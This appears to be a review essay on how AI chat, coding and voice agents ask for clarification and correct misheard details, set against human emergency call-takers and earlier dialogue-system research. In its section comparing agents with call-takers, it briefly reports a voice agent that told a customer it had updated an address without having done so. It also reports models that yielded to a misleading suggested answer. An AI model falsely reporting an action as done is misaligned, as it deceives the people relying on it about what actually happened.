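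The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and GPT-4o's fell to zero. The passages made an answer easier to find but could not show which question the person had meant. A dispatch system that looks up addresses could create the same false confidence by returning a match that looks right but is for the wrong house.

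### Problems with no answer, and "Are you sure?"

In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models 5,111 school mathematics problems instead of factual questions, which usually have some defensible answer. Of these problems, 2,511 could be solved and 2,600 could not, for example because a number was missing or impossible. In one of the unsolvable problems, a girl lays out crayons in 16 rows with minus six crayons in each.

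| Model | Solved the solvable problems | Responded appropriately to the unsolvable ones | Wrong replies to unsolvable problems that mentioned what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95% | 18% | 53% |

Responses such as "This cannot be determined" also counted as appropriate, so the models may have asked for the missing fact less often than the middle column suggests. The last column is approximate, because the program that produced it was right about 75% of the time. It still suggests that models often note that something is wrong with the problem and then give a number anyway.

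The researchers told the models to put their final answer in a box so that it could be marked automatically, and this may have lowered the scores. The instruction implies that there is an answer to give, and a model that follows instructions closely may produce one for that reason alone. Measuring the effect would require a second run without the instruction.

The researchers then challenged every reply in three ways. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the particular answer was correct, or suggested a different one ("Shouldn't it be 36?"). These challenges resemble the open request, the restricted request and the candidate understanding that people use with one another, except that the suggestion of 36 was deliberately misleading.

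GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely changed their answers when challenged. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also about three-quarters of its wrong answers to unsolvable ones. DeepSeek's model changed its answers much more often. After a plain "Are you sure?" it kept only 57% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but corrected about half of its wrong answers to unsolvable ones.

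Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers on the solvable problems. On the unsolvable ones, it corrected between 34% and 46% of its wrong answers after the two neutral questions, but only 13% after the misleading suggestion. After that suggestion, it gave 36 as the answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. Mistral 7B adopted the suggestion on solvable problems as well.

How firmly a model should hold to its answer depends on who knows the right one. A user's doubt does not change the result of a sum, so a model should not accept a wrong suggestion in arithmetic. But the caller is the authority on a house number, so a system that has written "fifty" should change it at once when the caller asks, "Shouldn't it be fifteen?" A model that always holds firm or always yields will get one of these cases wrong.

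"Are you sure?" also supplies no new information, unlike a third-position repair such as "No, I meant fifteen", so resistance to it doesn't show that a current model would ignore a real correction. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balaraman and others in which GPT models often failed to use such corrections properly, but those models are old. Whether systems that listen and speak take corrections well is a separate question.

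### Coding agents in 2026

The clearest test of the newest models comes from software work, where a misunderstanding can make the program fail. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. It then has to build the software without further help, and it passes a task only if the program meets every test.

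OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, the best result of nine models, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 63%. For two smaller models, the researchers also measured how much the questions helped.

| Model | No questions allowed | After asking the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss caused by missing information. These agents can evidently ask useful questions over several rounds, whereas GPT-3.5 rarely asked any. But their instructions required them to clarify the important details before starting, so the results don't show whether they would have asked without being told to. The simulated client was also unusually helpful, because a second model checked each of its replies for accuracy before the agent saw it.

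The agents sometimes misunderstood the answers they received. In a separate run, the researchers quizzed each agent on what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agents got 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained wrong. A final read-back of the requirements might have caught some of these misunderstandings.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate". The rule is a guideline, so it is a default rather than a firm requirement.

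The October 2025 version goes further for models that take actions. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the model should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". Call-takers face a similar problem when they pick out the uncertainties that matter. The guidance leaves the model to judge when a question is appropriate, which is the hard part.

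Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* is the corresponding document for Claude. Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so an emergency centre that bought a specialised product couldn't assume that the document described that product. These documents set out what developers intend, and only tests can establish how often a model asks for clarification.

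### Is a low rate of questions a fault?

People mostly come to a chatbot for an answer. Someone who types "Who played Annie?" may prefer a reply about the best-known film to a question about which one they meant, and they can correct a wrong guess with another message. Clark and Brennan's account of grounding supports this view, since it requires only enough understanding for the purpose at hand. The findings about people also support it. People ask for clarification in a few per cent of sentences, human assistants in MultiWOZ asked no more often than the chatbots did, and the Minecraft builders guessed at unclear phrases and kept building.

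So a low rate of asking for clarification is not a fault in itself, and a model that asked about every possible ambiguity would be exhausting to use. But guessing is much harder to defend where it has visibly failed. Chatbot users made corrections in 18% of their turns, which suggests that many of the guesses were wrong, although some of those users had probably changed their minds or asked for something the model couldn't do. Guessing rarely worked in the coding tasks, where the pass rates were 5% and 6%. It also can't supply a number that a mathematics problem leaves out.

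A model can often answer without asking for clarification by stating its assumption, as in "In the 1982 film, Annie was played by Aileen Quinn." This saves the user a question when the guess is right and, like a call-taker's read-back, lets the user correct it when it is wrong. It works only if the assumption is easy to notice. A caveat in the middle of a long reply is easy to miss when a number stated confidently follows it, and a frightened caller may miss even a short caveat.

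Counting questions is therefore a poor way to compare models with people. Two systems could each ask questions in 3% of their turns, but one might ask for the house number and the other for the spelling of the caller's surname. A better test would give people and models the same reports, with several unclear details, only some of which affect what help is sent or where. The instructions would not mention asking questions. The Minecraft study comes closest because it used the same conversations for both, but its instructions told the models to ask, and a misunderstanding could affect only a few coloured blocks.

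## Do voice agents correct what they mishear?

A voice agent that is unsure of a house number can read it back or ask for it digit by digit, as call-takers do. Most of the evidence on how well agents do this dates from 2026 and comes from simulated customer-service calls.

### Taking down one detail exactly

*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) is the test that comes closest to a call-taker's job of getting a name or address exactly right. In each of its 200 tasks, the agent phones someone whose record has a gap, asks for the missing detail and enters it in a database. The tasks cover ten kinds of detail, including addresses, people's names, phone numbers, dates and medications, and half of the values are deliberately hard, such as a rare surname or a long code. The agent has four minutes, can submit only once, and fails if a single character is wrong.

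A language model with a synthetic voice plays the caller. It is unusually cooperative in that it spells accurately when asked and corrects wrong read-backs, but it never volunteers information.

Each agent attempted every task under three conditions. The first was an ordinary call. The second added background noise, muffling and brief dropouts. In the third, the caller interrupted, restarted sentences and made sounds like "mm-hmm" while the agent was talking. An agent passed a task only if it got the detail right under all three.

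The agents also received two sets of instructions. One required the record to be exactly right and suggested checking letter by letter when unsure, but let the agent decide when and how to check. The other, a scaffold, prescribed the steps: ask, get the caller to spell the detail or read it back, correct any error, confirm, and only then submit.

| System | Passed with its own strategy | Passed with the scaffold |
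|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Voice | 41% | 54% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, most reasoning | 20% | 39% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, least reasoning | 15% | 46% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 14% | 37% |

The scaffold made calls 21 to 28 seconds longer. More reasoning helped OpenAI's model slightly when it chose its own strategy, but with the scaffold, the version that reasoned least did better. An agent that did the same tasks in writing got all 200 right, so the voice agents had trouble with hearing and correcting rather than with understanding the job.

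Requiring success in all three conditions makes the scores look worse than a single caller's chances. In the ordinary condition alone, the agents got about 54% of the details right with their own strategies and 79% with the scaffold. But the requirement also exposes the agents' unpredictability, which makes one successful test call weak evidence that the next will succeed. In three runs under identical ordinary conditions with the scaffold, OpenAI's model scored between 74.5% and 77% each time but got only 103 of the 200 tasks right in all three. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) found the same instability in 12 voice systems. The share of scenarios that a system handled accurately at least once was typically 44 percentage points higher than the share it handled accurately every time.

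With their own strategies, the agents passed 60% of the tasks with dates, 47% with phone numbers, 30% with people's names and only 10% with addresses. Dates and phone numbers follow a fixed format, which limits what the agent could have heard. A street name can be almost anything, and the agents had no list of streets to check it against.

### Where the corrections fail

The first version the agents wrote down was wrong for 69% of details with OpenAI's model (at its highest reasoning setting), 65% with Google's and 42% with xAI's.

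An agent has to check an entry before it can correct it. OpenAI's model checked 66% of its wrong entries and Google's 64%, compared with 50% of their correct ones. Both could evidently distinguish likely errors to some extent, but they left about a third of their errors unchecked. Grok checked nearly every entry, right or wrong, so it hardly needed to judge which ones were likely to be wrong.

Most of the checks then failed. OpenAI's model ended up with the right value for 27% of the errors it checked, Google's for 37% and xAI's for 24%. A person who asks "Fifty?" and hears "No, fifteen" normally accepts the correction, but the agents often kept the wrong value or made up a new one.

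Across the three models, the chance of recovering from a wrong first entry depended on what the agent did next:

| What the agent did | Wrong entries that ended up right |
|---|---|
| No check | 10% |
| Asked for spelling only | 24% |
| Read back only | 26% |
| Both | 35% |

The agents chose when to check, so these differences don't measure how much each technique helps. If the agents checked the hardest details most often, the table understates the benefit of checking.

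Two reviewers also went through 90 failed calls and blamed the agent for 81. They classed 42 of those as transcription errors and 16 as errors of logic, and disagreed about the type of some others. Transcription errors may explain why checking so often fails, because an agent that asks for a spelling still has to hear the letters correctly.

None of the three agents made more checks with the voice it heard worst. The simulated callers had five voices, and the gap in success between a model's best and worst voice was 27 points for OpenAI, 28 for Google and 15 for xAI. The lack of extra checks may be partly an artefact, because only Google's model showed statistically significant differences between voices, and an agent would have no reason to check more with a voice that came last by chance. When the systems were pooled, however, one voice was significantly easier than three of the others.

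Ray and Barres warn that their results are not evidence of differences among people or demographic groups. The test used five synthetic voices, which can't represent five populations. It was also only in English and used a single caller simulator, which received the agent's words as text and so could not mishear a read-back. Some real callers mishear or say "yes" to a wrong number, so a frightened person would probably be harder to help than the simulated caller. Ray works for Sierra and Barres for Mercor, the two AI companies that supported the research.

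### Noticing that a word is missing

An agent has to notice that it missed something before it can ask for a repeat. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pardon?* by taking a recording that contained the answer to a question and covering the answer with white noise. In a second copy, they covered an unimportant word instead, so the question could still be answered. In one recording, a speaker says that they like Miami and asks which city the other person likes most. The reply is "Boston is my favorite city", and in the masked version noise covers "Boston".

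The researchers combined two results into one score:

EAR = 2CR / (C + R)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of C and R. C is the share of questions that a model answers correctly when it can hear the answer, and R is its average repair score when it can't. A reply earns 1 if it identifies the gap and asks for the missing information, 0.5 if it only declines to answer, and 0 otherwise. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model that always answers or always asks scores zero.

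The table gives the scores out of 100, with the combined score worked out from the other two.

| Model | Short talk: C | R | Combined | Longer recordings: C | R | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 40.6 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
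| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 37.7 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 70.3 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 51.5 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 |

Most models that answered well rarely noticed when noise covered the answer. With "Boston" masked, all four models the researchers quote named another city. Most models did much better when the burst of noise was longer, so a short gap in an otherwise clear sentence seems to be the hardest to notice. A brief dropout over a house number would leave the same kind of gap. Telling the models to transcribe the recording before answering helped little.

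The test is somewhat unfair as a measure of repair. The model listens to a recording of other people and answers a written question about it, so it can't ask the speakers to repeat themselves. Saying that the city is inaudible is a sensible response, but it may earn only half a point. Even so, inventing a city is a mistake. All seven models are now old. The test also stops after one reply, so it can't show what a model would do if it heard the words again.

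### Choosing which words to ask about

In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) present PARDON, which they designed to pick out the stretch of speech most worth repeating.

PARDON runs alongside a speech recogniser and estimates, word by word, whether clearer audio would improve the transcript. The researchers trained it on conversations recorded simultaneously by a distant microphone and one close to the speaker. If the recogniser's transcripts of the two recordings differed, a clearer repetition would probably have helped, but if both had the same wrong word, perhaps because two words sound identical, asking again would have been pointless.

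The system groups neighboring doubtful words, weighs the likely benefit of asking about them against the disruption of interrupting, and asks the speaker to repeat that part. For an address on Alder Street, it might say, "I didn't catch what you said between 'at' and 'Alder'. Could you repeat it?" This is a restricted request, like "Which number?" A language model then fits the repetition into the transcript but can't change any other words.

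On recordings of meetings, where the recogniser started with a word error rate of 30%, PARDON removed 23% of the errors when the repetitions were synthetic speech and 16% when the repetitions came from the close microphone, which also picked up hesitations and other people's voices. No real speaker responded to a request in either case.

These gains required about five interruptions a minute, judging by the limits the researchers set. In the twelve-language study of informal talk, people initiated repair about once every 1.4 minutes. An emergency caller would hardly tolerate seven times that rate, but a call-taking system could confine its questions to the address. Parashar and colleagues also point out that speakers whose accents the recogniser handles badly might be interrupted more often, but they have not measured this.

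### Noise and other people's voices

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight. The agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear audio and American accents, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. A text model that reasons before answering completed 85%.

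The researchers then tested each difficulty separately on the shopping tasks. Varied accents lowered success by 10 points on average, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. The drop from accents was 18 points for xAI's agent and only one point for Google's. Bogavelli and colleagues object that the simulated callers' personalities changed along with their accents, so some of the drop may not be due to accent.

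The type of noise matters a great deal. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) had 14 voice systems take calls about electricity bills, each with two to four requests.

| Background | Calls completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Street noise did no measurable harm, but a television in the background ruined most calls. Agents mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it, or stopped partway through their own replies. The researchers had set up at least two of the systems without noise reduction, so better settings might help. The researchers work for Veris AI, whose platform ran the simulations. They excluded 402 of the 4,200 calls because of faults in the test itself.

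Emergency calls often have other voices in the background. An agent that ignored them all would lose information, since a relative shouting from the next room may be the one who knows what happened.

The newest systems may also do better than the older ones tested in these studies. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live completed 40% of the billing calls, while its Gemini 3.1 Live completed 26%.

### Recognising the caller's "what?"

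Callers need to initiate repair too, for instance when they don't understand an instruction. An agent has to distinguish "Mm?", which needs an answer, from "mm-hmm", which doesn't. In the τ-Voice calls, OpenAI's agent correctly ignored only 6% of acknowledgements, coughs and remarks meant for someone else. The other two agents ignored a little over half, but they also failed to answer some things they should have.

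Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025), in *Mm, Wat?*, trained a program to detect such requests in Dutch, using recordings of 19 pairs of people describing strange objects to each other. The program combined the words with features of the voice, such as pauses and loudness, and scored 94.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed requests and false alarms. Programs given only the words scored about 80, and those given only the sound scored between 71 and 77.

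An agent on a live call could not reach that score, because the program also used what the speakers said after the request. Without those later remarks, it scored about 83. The test also contained about as many requests as ordinary remarks, but requests are rare in conversation. If 30 of 1,000 remarks were requests for clarification, which is close to the rate in British speech, the program at its best would catch about 29 of them but would also mistake about 68 ordinary remarks for requests.

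Most of the requests were guesses, such as "horizontally?" Only 10 of the 293 were open requests like "what?", and one that the program missed was "sorry again?", which is the kind of thing a frightened caller may well say.

### Hearing distress but acting on the words

Sometimes a voice agent hears every word correctly, but the words are misleading. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four voice systems play a 911 dispatcher calling back after a dropped call. The caller says it was an accident and everything is fine, either calmly or while crying.

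All four systems ended the call in all five runs, whether the caller was crying or calm. But when the researchers played them the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, three could reliably tell the crying version from the calm one. The fourth, a smaller Alibaba model, called the calm version distressed in 15 of 20 runs.

Instructions made little difference here. The researchers told the systems to listen to how the caller sounded and not to end the call based on the words alone if the tone suggested danger. The systems mentioned the distress more often, but stayed on the line in only one of 20 runs. The same kind of instruction worked better in a bank scenario, where a customer authorises a transfer in a frightened voice. The systems approved the transfer in 19 of 20 runs without the instruction, but referred it to someone else in 15 of 20 runs with it.

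Bartelds and colleagues used synthetic speech, a single opening clip for each version of a scenario, and only five runs. Five human listeners confirmed that the crying was audible, but no dispatcher took the call, so the experiment doesn't establish how many people would have kept the line open.

### How agents compare with call-takers

Call-takers in Perth checked addresses routinely, so they didn't have to suspect a mistake first. Without a scaffold, only Grok came close to doing this. A call-taker's read-back also usually matches the record, because the same person is speaking and typing. A voice agent can say one thing and record another. One agent in the τ-Voice tests told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having changed anything. Callers can hear an agent's assurance but can't see what it did, which is why the simulated callers in the billing calls considered 2,072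 calls successful when 1,122 of them (54%) had failed. An emergency centre would need to generate the read-back from the saved record so that the caller's "yes" confirms what was saved.

**Spelling.** Ray and colleagues told their agents to ask for names and email addresses letter by letter. The agents still got them wrong, and these errors were the most common obstacle to completing a task. The agents had to get every letter right, unlike a call-taker searching for a street on a screen.

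**Checking against a record.** Ray and Barres tried something similar in tasks with two or three missing details. When the system checked each detail as the agent entered it and allowed another try, the share of calls with every detail right rose from 64% to 82%. A dispatch system could do part of this by rejecting addresses that don't exist, but it would still accept a real address that was wrong.

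PARDON's questions about the missing part are as specific as a good call-taker's. The models in *Pardon?* mostly failed at the earlier step of noticing that something was missing.

A caller who says "fifty, sorry, fifteen" has corrected herself before a call-taker finishes typing, but a fast voice agent may already have acted on "fifty". In *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) use a similar example, a parcel for fifteen Oak Street. They argue that tests should count wrong actions even if the agent later undoes them.

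Call-takers have sometimes relied too much on a caller's voice, as when one doubted a caller because he sounded calm. The systems in the 911 callback relied on it too little.

None of these studies measures whether an agent can offer a choice such as "One five or five zero?", find a place from a description of landmarks, or rephrase a question for someone with limited English. They also don't test whether an agent leaves a minor misunderstanding alone when it should.

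### Have people and agents taken the same calls?

No published study seems to have given call-takers and voice agents the same emergency calls to handle from beginning to end. Ray and Barres did not test people on their 200 tasks, so nobody knows how many of the addresses a trained call-taker would have got right.

The closest evidence comes from tests of single decisions. Mangla's *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) uses 183 short scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes what the agent should do. In one, a caller reports a gas smell and the line cuts out during the address, so the agent should call back rather than send a crew. In another, noise covers the name of a drug, and the agent should ask for a repeat. Mangla gave the scenarios to 28 systems, and about 20 volunteers chose from the same actions after hearing many of the same clips in an online game.

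When the sound warranted a protective step, the typical system carried out the routine request 38% of the time, compared with 18% for the volunteers. The volunteers overreacted to 21% of ordinary calls, compared with 11% for the typical system. On the calls where the sound mattered, the best system chose the right action about as often as the volunteers, but the sample was too small to show that they were equal.

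The volunteers and the systems were tested under slightly different conditions. The volunteers were told in the game that the caller's voice would reveal the right move. For many scenarios, the systems received written rules that the volunteers did not see. Almost all the clips used one synthetic voice, and the volunteers were not a sample of trained call-takers.

When their instructions said what to do about a caller's emotional state, the four leading systems responded to it much better than a system that only read a transcript, but without such instructions they did no better. In calls that needed protection, they followed the words alone 6% of the time when they recognised panic, gasping or grief, and 52% of the time when they recognised quieter signs such as confusion, slurring or resignation.

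## When is a clarification question worth the delay?

Reading back a house number takes a few seconds, while sending an engine to the wrong house can cost many minutes. Whether to check depends on how likely a mistake is, but also on how likely the check is to fix it. Five quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- *p* is the chance that the current reading is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if help goes out on a wrong reading.
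- *r* is the chance that asking fixes a wrong reading.
- *f* is the chance that asking spoils a correct one, for instance because the listener mishears the answer.
- *c* is the cost of asking.

A call-taker who doesn't ask can expect to lose *pL* on average. One who asks always pays *c*. They also lose *L* if the reading was wrong and the question didn't fix it, or if it was right and the question spoiled it. Asking is better when

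pL > c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)fL

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves the rule:

**p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·L**

The left side is the expected benefit of asking, and the right side is the harm from the delay and any new mistakes. Solving for *p* shows that asking is worthwhile when *p* is greater than (c + fL) / ((r + f)L).

Suppose, to invent some figures, that going to the wrong house on Alder Street costs 600 seconds and a read-back takes 6.

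| Chance of fixing an error (r) | Chance of spoiling a correct reading (f) | Ask when p is above | Average saving when p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.1% | 48 seconds |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.3% | 12 seconds |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 6.5% | 7 seconds |

The voice agents in Ray and Barres's test achieved an *r* close to 0.3 on the errors they checked. An agent that repairs errors poorly gains less from asking, so it needs stronger grounds for doubt before a question is worthwhile. Spoiling one correct reading in a hundred adds about 6 seconds per question on average, as much as the question itself takes.

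A poor agent still shouldn't send the engine without checking. With a 10% chance of error and an *r* of 0.3, the average loss is 60 seconds without a question and 48 with one. Both are bad, so the agent would do better to try another method, such as asking for the digits or a landmark, or to pass the call to a person.

The other quantities vary too. If a dispatcher is already sending help while the call-taker asks questions, 6 seconds of talk may not delay the patient's care. A letter-by-letter spelling that takes 25 seconds raises the first threshold in the table from 1.1% to 4.6%.

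The idea behind the rule appeared around 2000 in Paek and Horvitz's *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, which described people as weighing the trouble of asking now against the trouble of sorting out a misunderstanding later. Paek and Horvitz built a computer receptionist for Microsoft's offices that chose its replies on the same principle. Its choice also depended on whether the visitor seemed to be talking to it, because asking about a remark meant for someone else would be pointless.

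### Confidence thresholds

Most telephone systems of that period used a simpler method. Their designers set thresholds on the speech recogniser's confidence score to choose among four responses. *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter on such systems, describes the usual scheme, shown here for a system that has heard a caller's number as "fifty".

| Confidence | Response | On Alder Street | If the caller doesn't object or confirm |
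|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accept | "Is anyone inside?" | The system keeps "fifty" |
| Fairly high | Implicit confirmation | "Fifty Alder Street. Is anyone inside?" | The system keeps "fifty" |
| Fairly low | Explicit confirmation | "Did you say fifty?" | The system drops "fifty" |
| Low | Reject | "What did you say?" | The system has no number |

Designers often chose the thresholds by intuition. A higher threshold accepts fewer wrong readings but rejects more correct ones, so with enough recordings designers could pick the threshold with the fewest total errors. This method treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) tested that assumption in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, using calls to an automated room-booking line. In their statistical model, misunderstandings reduced a caller's chance of getting the right room about 2.2 times as much as non-understandings did.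 The ratio is probably much higher for a house number.

Implicit confirmation saves a turn, but it relies on the caller to object. The thesis chapter cites an analysis of calls about train times in which users responded to implicit confirmations with an outright "no" in only 15.4% of cases. *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs* reports that users who discovered an error through an implicit confirmation were less likely to get back on track, and took longer to do so, than those who learned of it in other ways, such as a rejection.

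*Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) replaced fixed thresholds with estimates of how many syllables each decision would add to the dialogue. Skantze chose syllables because the total number spoken was the best predictor of user satisfaction. The data were 2,007 utterances from 16 Swedish speakers whom a computer guided through a virtual city. The computer couldn't detect their locations, so they had to describe their surroundings.

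Users failed to correct the system 82% of the time when it repeated a wrong interpretation in passing, and they failed to confirm a correct interpretation 33% of the time when it asked about one. Skantze suggests that users often didn't recognise what a fragment like "Red?" was for, partly because the synthetic voice lacked suitable intonation. A frightened caller may also not recognise that such a fragment is a request for confirmation.

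The best response also depended on what the user had said. The ranges in this table are calculated from Skantze's cost estimates.

| What the system heard | Cost of a misunderstanding | Explicit confirmation is cheapest when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|
| "I can see a two storey building" | 11 syllables | Never |
| "I can see a mailbox" | 76 syllables | 11% to 76% |
| "I want to go to an ATM" | 262 syllables | 47% to 96% |

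Whether a clarification question is worth the delay depends partly on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. A system giving walking directions may be unsure whether it has correctly understood a user's mention of a two-storey building, a mailbox or a destination. Many buildings have two storeys, so that detail hardly narrows down where the user is, and a mistake does little harm. A mistake about a mailbox matters more because the mailbox rules out 78% of the possible positions. A mistake about the destination is worst because the user may walk all the way to the wrong place before finding out. An emergency address is most like the destination. If the system needed the same level of certainty for all three details, it would ask too many questions about storeys or too few about destinations.

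These figures come from a system with hand-set thresholds and would change once the system behaved differently. Skantze had not yet tested the new method on users.

### Recovering after a failure to understand

After rejecting an utterance, a system has no usable reading of it and needs the response most likely to get one. In *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, Skantze studied what people do in this position. A later thesis chapter, *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, gives the full results.

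Eight pairs of Swedish speakers held 40 conversations. One person in each pair, the user, had to find a department on a simulated campus. The other, the operator, had a map but couldn't see where the user was or hear them, and could only read a speech recogniser's transcript of the user's words, with doubtful words in paler type. The recogniser's word error rate was about 42%. Software distorted the operator's voice, but users could understand it fairly easily.

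The pairs still completed 80% of the tasks within ten minutes, and the operators seldom misunderstood. They were good at judging which words to trust. When they understood nothing, they were about equally likely to say so or repeat themselves, to give the next direction anyway, or to ask a new question about the user's surroundings, such as "Can you see a restaurant sign?"

Only the new question led to significantly fewer non-understandings in the user's next utterance, probably because it made the answer more predictable for both the recogniser and the operator. Shorter answers don't explain the effect, since answers to the new question averaged 8.6 words, compared with 7.4 after an admission or a repeated utterance.

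Bohus and Rudnicky compared ten ways for a room-booking system to respond when it failed to understand a caller. Their 46 participants made up to ten calls each. For about half of the participants, the system picked one of the ten responses at random each time. A recovery meant that the system correctly understood the caller's next turn.

| What the system did | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
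| Gave full help, including where the booking stood | 58.5% |
| Briefly listed things the caller could say | 56.5% |
| Repeated its question | 49.2% |
| Explained its question and listed things to say | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeated its question at greater length | 37.7% |
| Said only that it had not understood | 35.7% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

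Both experiments support asking a new question rather than saying "please repeat". One reason is that a recogniser is likely to fail again on words it has just failed on, especially if the caller repeats them with exaggerated care. The chapter on miscommunication cites a 1998 study of another system in which the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correct recognition and 44% after an incorrect one.

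Moving on without clarification doesn't supply the missing answer. If the system stops asking whether the caller wants a large room and suggests one, the caller can turn it down. In Skantze's experiment, a wrong guess about the user's position also soon became obvious. A call-taker can come back to a house number later, or find the house by a landmark, but can't do without a location. Taking down an address is more like taking dictation than solving a problem together. The thesis chapter on recovery describes later experiments in which people asked for clarification much more often when taking dictation than when solving a problem together, with the same amount of noise.

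Asking for a repeat can also work well at the right moment. When a human who could hear the caller chose the response for the other participants, the recovery rate for "please repeat" rose from 33.7% to 53.0%. A repeat probably helps when a slammed door drowns out the caller, but not when the caller uses a word missing from the system's vocabulary. Hearing the caller gave the human an advantage over the software, so the result shows only that better choices were possible.

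### Choosing the most useful question

A call-taker who has time for one question has to decide which uncertainty to settle. Decision theorists use the expected value of information for this: how much better the listener's next decision is likely to be, averaged over the possible answers. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, applied a version of it to requests for technical help online:

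value of a question = sum over possible answers of (chance of that answer × usefulness of the request once it includes that answer)

"Learning to Ask Good Questions" gives the example of someone who needs help with a setting in the operating system Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because most answers would help. Asking the make of the person's wifi card is unlikely to help. Asking whether they have one exact version on one type of processor is too specific, because a "no" would rule out only that combination.

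Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 posts, each with another user's question and the answer to it, and trained a model on about 80% of them. For 500 of the posts kept back for testing, the model ranked ten candidate questions, and two experts judged the same ten. For 27.7% of these posts, the model's first choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best, compared with 17.5% for a random choice and 25.2% for a similar network that didn't average over answers. The experts seldom agreed on the best question, but each nearly always found the other's favourite acceptable. When the researchers removed the question the other user had asked from the candidates, the model's advantage over similar networks was no longer statistically significant.

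A question can remove more uncertainty than another but save less time. Suppose the Alder Street call-taker thinks there is a 5% chance that the number is wrong, which would delay the crew by 600 seconds, and a 50% chance that the smoke is at the caller's own house rather than next door, which would delay them by only 20 seconds because they would see it on arrival. If a question fixes either error 90% of the time, asking about the number saves 27 seconds on average and asking which house saves 9. The call-taker should ask about the number first, although they are much less sure about the house. A measure based on uncertainty alone, like the information gain that *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses, would put the question about the house first.

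In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make this calculation during a conversation. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then proposes questions, considers possible answers to each, and estimates how much those answers would improve its final choice. If the expected improvement from the best question exceeds a fixed penalty for asking, the model asks it. Otherwise, it acts. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. The tasks included guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses and choosing flights. The main alternative had the model ask questions until its stated confidence passed a threshold, which researchers had to set separately for each task.

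Whether a clarification question is worth the delay also depends on how likely the user is to correct a mistake afterwards. Suppose the call-taker says "Engines are on their way to fifty Alder Street" and 80% of callers would correct a wrong number, losing only 10 seconds. The average time lost to a misheard number then falls from 600 seconds to 128, and the first threshold on Alder Street rises from 1.1% to 5.2%. If only 18% would correct it, as with the implicit confirmations in Skantze's data, the threshold is 1.4%, so the call-taker should check almost as readily as before.

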